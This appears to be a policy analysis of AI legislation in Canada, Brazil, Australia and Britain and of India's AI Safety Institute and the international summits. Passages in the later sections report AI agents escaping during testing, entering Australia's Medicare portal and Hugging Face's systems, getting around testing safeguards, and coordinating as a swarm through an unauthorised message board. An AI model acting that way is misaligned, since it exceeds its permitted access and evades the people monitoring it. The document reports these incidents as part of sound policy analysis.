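Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which was mainly a rewrite of privacy law. The Act would have placed its heaviest duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. They would have had to reduce the risk of harm and biased output, monitor whether their safeguards worked, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the minister if a system was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaches would have gone up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The most serious offences would have carried prison terms and larger fines.

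The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to regulations, which the government expected to take about two years to write after the bill passed. A company selling software that ranks job applicants could not tell from the text whether it would have all these duties or almost none. The bill also defined harm as something that happens to an individual, so it was poorly suited to addressing damage to an election or a power grid. The official in charge of enforcement would have worked in the ministry that promotes the AI industry, a conflict of interest that India's MeitY shares.

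Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to set the details in a statute. The Montreal AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged legislators to pass a law soon and improve it afterwards. These are reasonable arguments for leaving technical standards to regulations, but they are much weaker when applied to the definition that decides who has to comply. The government seemed to accept the criticism in late 2023, when it proposed a list of seven classes of high-impact system and separate duties for general-purpose models. By then the bill was well over a year old, and the committee was studying a text that the government wanted to replace.

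The committee started going through Bill C-27 clause by clause in April 2024, beginning with privacy. It had not reached the AI provisions when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. The immediate cause of the bill's failure was a political crisis unrelated to AI, but the bill had already been in Parliament for two and a half years. Vague drafting and the decision to combine the AI provisions with a contested privacy law explain much of that delay.

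Canada was left with a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the government had published in September 2023 as a stopgap. Companies that sign it promise to assess risks, test their systems against attack and make AI-generated content detectable. Cohere, Canada's best-known model developer, signed. Tobias Lütke, head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused, and the company faced no consequences.

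Mark Carney's government, which won the April 2025 election, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on adoption and economic growth, and that he would not bring the old Act back in full. He planned to start with privacy law. The same party had stayed in power, but its changed view about growth made the old Act's return much less likely.

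### Brazil's bill 2338/2023

Brazil's bill had fewer drafting problems. A commission of jurists wrote the original text, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024.

Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, as the EU's AI Act does. It bans uses of "excessive" risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses include hiring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and the control of critical infrastructure. Companies behind these systems must assess the systems' effects on people's rights. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must also test for foreseeable dangers before release. Fines can reach 50 million reais for each violation or 2 per cent of revenue, and the authorities can suspend a system.

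The bill's best feature is the rights it gives individuals. If a university in Recife used software to rank applicants, a student it rejected could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it, without waiting for a regulator to notice a pattern. India's Guidelines recommend complaints procedures but do not give anyone a right to one.

The first of two disputes that shaped the bill's progress was about social media. Before the vote, senators removed platforms' recommendation systems from the high-risk list after opposition from technology companies and from conservatives who feared censorship. This made the bill easier to pass but left out one of the most widespread uses of AI.

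Copyright was harder to settle. The Senate's text requires developers to disclose which protected works they trained on and to pay for commercial use, and it lets owners refuse to have their works used. Musicians, writers and news publishers strongly supported this, arguing that companies were using their work to build products that compete with them. Industry groups replied that it would make training in Brazil more expensive than elsewhere. Their strongest argument is that the cost would fall mainly on Brazilian developers, because Brazilian courts can enforce the rules against them much more easily than against companies that train abroad. That is a good reason to reconsider the payment rule, but not impact assessments or the right to a human review.

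A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, took up the bill in May 2025 and finished the year without voting on it. Any changes the deputies make must go back to the Senate. The October 2026 general election also left less time for the bill, since Brazil's Congress does little work on contested bills during a campaign. The delay seems to be due more to organised opponents with specific interests at stake than to doubts about whether Brazil needs a law.

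Brazil has no AI law, but its existing institutions already regulate some uses of AI. The data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, and allowed it to resume only after the company agreed to give users better notice and a way to object. The electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns the same year. None of these powers was designed to address dangerous capabilities, and Brazil would need the bill's systemic-risk provisions, or similar ones, to question a developer about weapons-related capabilities.

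### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia's Labor government proposed ten "guardrails" for developers and deployers of high-risk AI on 5 September 2024, including risk management, testing before and after release, human control, a way for people to challenge decisions, and a final check that the company had complied. The industry minister, Ed Husic, issued a nearly identical voluntary standard on the same day so that companies could start early.

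The guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and advanced general-purpose models, the latter on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses. This is a better reason to regulate a model than the amount of computing used to train it, though applying it would also have covered many harmless models. The government had not decided what kind of law to pass, and asked for views on amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework that other laws would refer to, or writing a single AI Act.

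Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Husic lost his cabinet post in a factional reshuffle, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less committed to the guardrails. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had established where existing law fell short. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The National AI Plan of December 2025 adopted much the same approach, relying on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI safety institute to advise them.

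Like MeitY's committee in India, the commission argued that existing laws deal with most harms from AI and a separate law would duplicate rules on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. Husic, by then a backbencher, still called for a single AI Act, because amending laws one by one is slow and leaves companies with many different sets of duties. As in India, the case for relying on existing laws is strong for lending or hiring but weak for a model's dangerous capabilities.

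A new view of growth, backed by an official economic estimate, explains the Australian government's retreat better than business lobbying does. Lobbying may have helped change the government's mind, but companies did not get everything they wanted. In October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers train on Australian works without permission.

### Britain's postponed bill

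Britain's proposal was the narrowest and the most relevant to frontier models. In 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had decided against a law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He instead set up a government team to test models, and that team became the AI Security Institute.

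Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the planned bill would have required these companies to give their models to the Institute for testing. Developers had been doing this voluntarily, so the bill would have changed little for companies that kept their commitments.

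The government expected to introduce the bill within months, but repeatedly put it off because it feared a backlash from Donald Trump's incoming administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeats a Guardian report in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers were delaying it to please Trump. After protests from artists, ministers then decided on a larger bill that would also deal with copyright, and postponed it until after May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. This was a mistake if they still wanted the safety rules, because it tied a testing duty that affected a few companies, which had mostly agreed to it, to a copyright dispute between the technology industry and the publishing and music industries.

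Views about growth were changing too. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, the technology secretary responsible for the bill praised Britain as a country "not burdened by over-regulation". He also warned that a country without its own AI industry would always be "beholden to others".

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has taken the risks more seriously but has not promised the law. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for cyber defences, protecting public services and testing frontier models in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The journalist Shehab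 Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws".

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended not legislating by telling an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the position, since copyright owners can sue a developer but training on their work is unlikely to be a crime. The photo agency Getty Images had to abandon its claim that Stability AI unlawfully trained a model in Britain because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Even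 if Narayan were right about the law, it would not restrict models trained abroad and used in Britain.

### The committee's case for a law

The most thorough argument for legislation is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority. The MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among them, the government has no statutory power to get access to a model, demand evidence of safety before release, or stop a deployment; developers have no general duty to report incidents; and whistleblowers have too little protection.

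The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, and if the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what happens. The committee wanted developers to have a general duty to prevent harm, along with targeted rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse, rights for people harmed by AI, and an international convention.

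The MPs also argued that regulation would help growth, because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust, and recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose from a failure. It is less clear for the economy as a whole, because people often use products they distrust if they save time.

In October, Narayan made a different historical argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect child workers achieved little because nobody enforced them, and that progress began when the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He concluded that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws. He is right, but the comparison supports the committee's position more than his, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills,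 while the Institute's scientists need an invitation.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Narayan also said in that speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The first result was an addition to the existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours.

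On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could address loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks, for example through reports of near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation.

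Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment goes much further. On her reading, if an electricity company used a foreign model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. She also objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last stage for substantive changes, which left Parliament almost no time to examine it.

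The two descriptions are compatible, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose. Smith is right about the process. The British amendment also leaves much of its practical meaning to later rules, which Canada's experience suggests is another problem. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the government defined "frontier" and "incident" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

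The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it. Even on the broadest reading, it would affect developers only through the essential services that use their models. It could be quite useful against an AI agent that disrupts a water company, but it would be an indirect way to deal with a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since that person would not need to access any essential service's computers.

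### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain would be worse off if it legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, which is the government's main argument against a frontier AI law. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, and said that no single country could pass such a law alone. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) adds that he prefers to leave AI to the regulators of each sector, which is also India's approach.

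Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law. Reynolds's claim is better understood as a prediction that developers would rather leave Britain, a medium-sized market, than accept a testing requirement there.

According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures are fairly reassuring, although Smith presents them as a warning about regulation. Britain had no AI law, so its 7 per cent must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial choices. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, despite its demanding AI law. However, the comparison covers all releases, and the few most capable models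 matter most for cyber defence.

More seriously, officials fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose early access to American models, Constantin reports, citing The Guardian. Developers may share more with scientific advisers than with inspectors who can fine them. Early access is valuable because it can reveal risks that British hospitals and banks would want to know about before criminals do. For example, the Institute found that two OpenAI systems had completed its hardest hacking test in five hours.

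But Britain's access was already insecure without a law. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models before the Institute resumed its work in October. Narayan told Parliament that keeping pre-release access had taken weeks of work with the developers and the American government. The US export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was not a response to British regulation either.

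These episodes weaken Reynolds's argument because staying out of regulation did not protect Britain from losing access. They also strengthen it, because a British testing duty would be of little use if Washington prohibited the developer from complying. The developer would then have to break one country's law or withdraw from Britain. A workable law would need an exception for that case, and probably an agreement with the United States. It could still require companies to hand over existing test results, the same narrow duty that would suit India.

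### American pressure on other countries' rules

The United States has used trade as well as access to influence foreign rules on technology. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 the vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation". The same month Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or fines burden American companies, and in August he extended the threat to digital regulation in general. Canada is the clearest example that such threats can work. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later.

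American pressure did not necessarily stop all four AI proposals. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office. American pressure may have discouraged Carney's government from reviving it, but Solomon also had domestic reasons to concentrate on growth. In Australia, the Productivity Commission's advice is enough to explain the decision. Brazil faced some of the heaviest pressure. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on many Brazilian goods and investigated the country's trade practices, including those affecting digital services. But Trump linked the tariffs mainly to the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and the dispute over copyright began well before they were imposed.

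The evidence is strongest for Britain, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many observers linked the delayed bill and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration to an effort to avoid tariffs. By December 2026, a cabinet minister was openly citing dependence on foreign models as a reason not to legislate. The threat of losing access to those models is probably harder to resist than the threat of a tariff, because a government can estimate a tariff's cost and compensate exporters, but it cannot quickly replace a model that its cyber defenders rely on.

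### The 2026 incidents and the gap before release

According to Breese, Britain came under more pressure to legislate because of reports in September and October 2026 that American companies' AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wanted pre-release testing to become the norm. The government limited its legislative proposals to the cyber bill amendment and did not revive the 2024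 plan to make developers submit their models for testing.

The incidents are hard to use as an argument for the older proposals. In one of them, an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. The agents in these incidents were undergoing tests, and a duty that begins when a company puts a product on the market comes too late for an agent that escapes during testing. Australia's guardrails were mainly about AI that organisations supply or use in the country, so they might not have covered the Medicare case, although the victim was Australian.

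The British committee's list does address this by including controls on training, internal use and containment before release. Those are also the hardest rules for a middle power to enforce, since the laboratory is usually in the United States. A duty to notify the affected country would be easier to justify and to obey. But Baker pointed out that a company can report only what it has noticed, so it would also have to be required to monitor agents while they run.

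## The New Delhi summit and India's AI Safety Institute

Middle powers can't easily enforce their laws on American AI laboratories, so governments have also tried to manage AI risk through international agreement. India has taken part in many of these efforts. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental research group, in 2020 and chaired it in 2024. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology notes that CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, co-signed a French agency's analysis of the cyber risks of AI in February 2025. India took its most prominent role in February 2026, when it hosted the fourth in a series of AI summits that began in Britain.

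### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Matt Clifford, who helped him prepare it, told the UK Parliament that it focused on safety because AI had reached "an inflection point". In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Nidhi Singh and colleagues trace the first AI safety institutes and a regular scientific report on AI risk to that meeting. Balaraman Ravindran, who later chaired the committee that wrote MeitY's Guidelines, represented India on the report's advisory panel.

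The Seoul summit of May 2024 added plans for a network of institutes and voluntary commitments by companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments gave more time to public services, sustainability and access to infrastructure. India co-chaired the Paris summit, according to LatestLY's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

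| Summit | What India did | What the text covered on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Signed the declaration | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| Seoul, 2024 | Joined the ministers' statement, but not the leaders' declaration | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | Co-chaired and signed | A general wish for AI to be safe |
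| New Delhi, 2026 | Hosted and endorsed | Nothing specific |

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, saw India's decision to join the ministers in Seoul as a sign of political appetite for a national safety institute. India has gone further in international statements than in domestic policy. The ministers' statement covered AI help with biological weapons, which the Guidelines left out eighteen months later.

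### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration is a short text with seven themes, from workers' skills to energy use. The copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency that funds farming in poor countries. They include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which rarely endorse the same document. Of the seven countries compared with India here, only Vietnam is missing. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

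It was an easy text to endorse because it requires nothing of anyone. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times.

On computing power, the endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, and took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without necessarily agreeing with it. The declaration contains no pledge of chips or money, so a hospital in Mozambique, one of the endorsing countries, could not use it to claim computing time for a diagnostic model.

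In similar passages on development, governments took note of a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another, and of guiding principles for retraining workers. They also favoured open-source applications "where appropriate".

The declaration covers safety under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The one practical product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help a ministry check a chatbot before using it, but the declaration contains no request for developers to test their models.

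The governments at Bletchley had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and systems that might not follow human intentions. They also gave the developers of frontier models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. The closest equivalent in the New Delhi declaration was a clause stating that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration does not use the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "frontier". Its preamble uses Clifford's phrase "inflection point" to introduce a passage about sharing the benefits of AI.

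### The companies' commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced a separate set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The companies promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI, which governments could use to plan for changes in jobs, and to test how well their models work in different languages and cultures.

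Companies had promised much more about safety in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises commitments meant to make companies manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open enough for outsiders to judge. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that companies were meant to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed one. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at first, and no Indian company did.

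The New Delhi commitments did not replace those from Seoul, so the American companies that signed both still have their earlier safety promises to keep. The Indian companies have promised only to report on usage and test their models in different languages. Their lack of safety promises matters little while their models are small, but a summit in their own capital was a good opportunity to ask them for more.

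The promise on languages could still improve safety. A model might refuse to write a script for bank fraud in English but write one in Marathi, because its developer did most of the safety training in English. Testing in Marathi would reveal the problem. But a company could keep its promise by measuring how well the model translates or answers exam questions, without checking what it refuses to do.

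### Whether safety was pushed aside

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found that the week brought a lot of investment but few binding commitments. Many participants had hoped middle powers would gain more influence over AI, and some of them left with mixed feelings. The direction of the summits had already drawn complaints a year earlier, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

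The summit texts support the complaint that governments pushed safety aside. The Bletchley declaration had at least raised the possibility of losing control over AI models. Omitting it looked worse by July, after OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face's systems.

Defenders of the New Delhi agenda reply that poorer countries will join a process only if it also serves their needs. Talks only about the dangers of models they can barely afford to use would not attract them much. The number of signatories seems to support this, since 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley and three times as many endorsed the New Delhi text.

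But the totals are not a fair comparison, because Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all signed the Bletchley declaration, so its language on catastrophic harm evidently did not drive them away. They may also have more to lose than richer countries from an engineered epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks, because they have fewer hospital beds and security specialists. The reply is a good reason to add access and development to the agenda, but not to remove severe risks from it.

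American objections probably explain the removal better. The United States rejected the Paris statement, which still called for AI to be safe, and endorsed the New Delhi one, which did not. This is an inference from the texts, and other governments may also have wanted the language removed. If the inference is right, India gave up the language on severe risks in return for a document that both Washington and Beijing would endorse. That could be worthwhile if later summits build on the agreement, but by itself the declaration does almost nothing about dangerous models.

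### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Some people in the technology industry had feared that the institute would become a rule-making body and another extension of the regulatory state, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2024). In December 2024 the opposition MP Derek O'Brien asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator. The junior minister's written answer, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covered India's rankings in AI skills, its plans for graphics processors and 27 planned data laboratories, but did not address O'Brien's question.

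MeitY's Guidelines assign India's AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and give regulators technical advice. It has no power to demand access to a model, investigate an incident or delay a release. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants an independent regulator with all those powers for frontier AI, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale, or until a system used in India causes systemic harm. Both want India to be able to test AI independently, and it could start doing so without settling their disagreement over regulatory powers.

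It is unclear whether the institute exists. IndiaAI wrote in its 2025 call for partners that the institute "has been established", but in July 2026 the junior IT minister told Parliament that it was still "being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). On 1 October, the Hindustan Times column *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) treated it as something India did not yet have. A week later, twenty months after the announcement, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

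Under the institute's hub-and-spoke design, IndiaAI would run the hub, and each partner would set up a "cell" to do the work the hub assigned. Universities, research bodies, companies and start-ups could apply between May and July 2025. This is a cheap way to use existing expertise, and it could suit research on Indian languages very well, since no single laboratory has speakers of them all.

IndiaAI had selected thirteen projects by October 2026, out of 25 tools and frameworks that the government once planned. The first eight include:

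- a method at IIT Jodhpur for making generative models forget things they have learned;
- work at the National Institute of Technology Raipur on reducing bias in health care systems;
- tools at IIIT Delhi for measuring whether a model is fair;
- ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit from Civic Data Labs that lets the people affected by an algorithm take part in auditing it.

The later projects include work on detecting deepfakes. Most of the work concerns everyday harms. The Jodhpur project is the most relevant to misuse, because a developer could use this kind of method to remove knowledge about pathogens from a finished model. None of the project titles mentions weapons, hacking ability or loss of control.

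Official descriptions of the institute mention no director, staff count or completed test of a frontier model. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". Producing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, is one of the institute's official duties.

### Money, staff and access compared with Britain

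According to the parliamentary committee's report, the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget allocates 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent of the total, to the whole "Safe & Trusted AI" programme, which includes the institute. Computing power gets 44 per cent, and the allowance for overheads and contingencies is five times as large as the safety budget.

A shortage of funds does not explain this. The government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the Mission in 2025–26 and later cut the figure to 8 billion, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The Mission had spent only 192 million rupees the year before. The 12 billion rupees cut was almost sixty times the cost of the safety programme.

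The team behind Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, more than 150 times the Indian programme's yearly average. The real gap is smaller because Indian researchers cost less and their universities already pay many of them. It is still large enough to explain why the Indian institute publishes calls for proposals rather than results like the British institute's on hacking and agents that escape their limits.

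The two institutes are much closer in power than in budget, since neither can force a developer to hand over a model. In May 2024 British MPs expressed "major concern" that their institute could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. The British institute later obtained early access by negotiating and because its scientists could tell developers things they wanted to know about their models, but the US government was able to interrupt that access in 2026.

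India's most important access to an AI model in 2026 was to Anthropic's Mythos, and it went to CERT-In rather than the AI Safety Institute. CERT-In was a sensible choice for finding software flaws because it already had staff and a legal mandate. But its job is to protect Indian computers, so it has no particular reason to check whether the model would help someone make a toxin or would hide its own behaviour from testers.

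Suppose a developer offered the Indian institute two weeks of access to an unreleased model. The hub would have to decide which cells should take part, perhaps a university in Rajasthan, a start-up in Bengaluru and a charity in Delhi. The developer would want to know who could see the model, where the computers were and who would be responsible for a leak. The two weeks might be over before everyone had signed an agreement. A central team of even ten or fifteen people with secure computers would solve most of this problem and leave the cells free to work on public models.

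### The network that India has not joined

India is not a member of the international network that governments with safety institutes formed in November 2024. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

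The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member, CAISI, had already dropped "safety" from its own name, and writes of promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence". The New Delhi declaration, issued two months after the network's renaming, did not contain the word either.

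It is unclear why India has not joined the network. Its government wants the institute to work with foreign counterparts, and the network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. Kenya's membership shows that a country does not have to be rich to join. A country may not need a formally established institute either. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the participants in one joint test as institutes and "government mandated offices".

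The network's first joint test took place in October and November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean teams examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they used three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers, then compared how these affected the scores. None of the benchmarks measures danger, but the exercise was useful because two governments that test the same model with different settings can reach different conclusions, and a developer could then quote whichever result it preferred.

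Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next test, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The teams examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm. The teams also used an AI model to grade the answers, but its reliability varied too, so people still had to check its work.

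The study tested whether AI models are safe in ten languages, including Telugu, which more than 80 million Indians speak. Nine members of the network took part, and India was not among them. An Indian institute would probably have more to contribute on this subject than on most others.

A third exercise, in 2025, examined AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Because agent testing was so new, the participants concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models. Governments have mostly learned how to measure AI from the three exercises, which have not established whether any particular frontier model is safe to release.

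India can use much of this work without joining. In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first guide for outside evaluators, and it expects governments beyond its membership to need such methods (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, keep proper logs and draw out a model's full abilities, since a test that doesn't draw them out can make a dangerous model look harmless. An Indian team could also immediately follow the French institute's published advice for evaluators with little money, which is to first identify the decision a test is meant to inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

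By not joining, India misses the discussions where members decide what to test next. Membership would not give it access to unreleased models, because each government has to negotiate that access with developers itself.

### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Indian officials want more influence over international rules by then. In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Afterwards, Shrivastava said the two countries should not write the rules alone, and that India and others had to be part of the consultation.

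India would have a stronger claim to that role if, by the Geneva summit, its institute had a director, a small permanent staff and published results on whether the leading models' safeguards work in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. India could also propose that the Geneva text keep the New Delhi text's language on access and restore the earlier warning about catastrophic harm, which India signed.

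## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI models

Some governments wanted an agreement on severe AI risks well before the Geneva summit. On 21 September 2026, the day before the annual debate of the United Nations General Assembly began, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders and ministers had signed it. The two-page political appeal is not binding, but it directly addresses the dangers that governments left out of the New Delhi declaration.

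Støre gathered some of the support by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The leaders and aides interviewed for the article thought the United States was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and economic growth. The organisers therefore went ahead without the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

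### The incidents behind the call

The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They named no company, but the best-known case at the time was in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A UN scientific panel published a brief on the case just as the General Assembly opened. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel said the agents worked as a swarm and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The message board is worrying because a company that monitors its agents one at a time could miss a plan divided among many of them.

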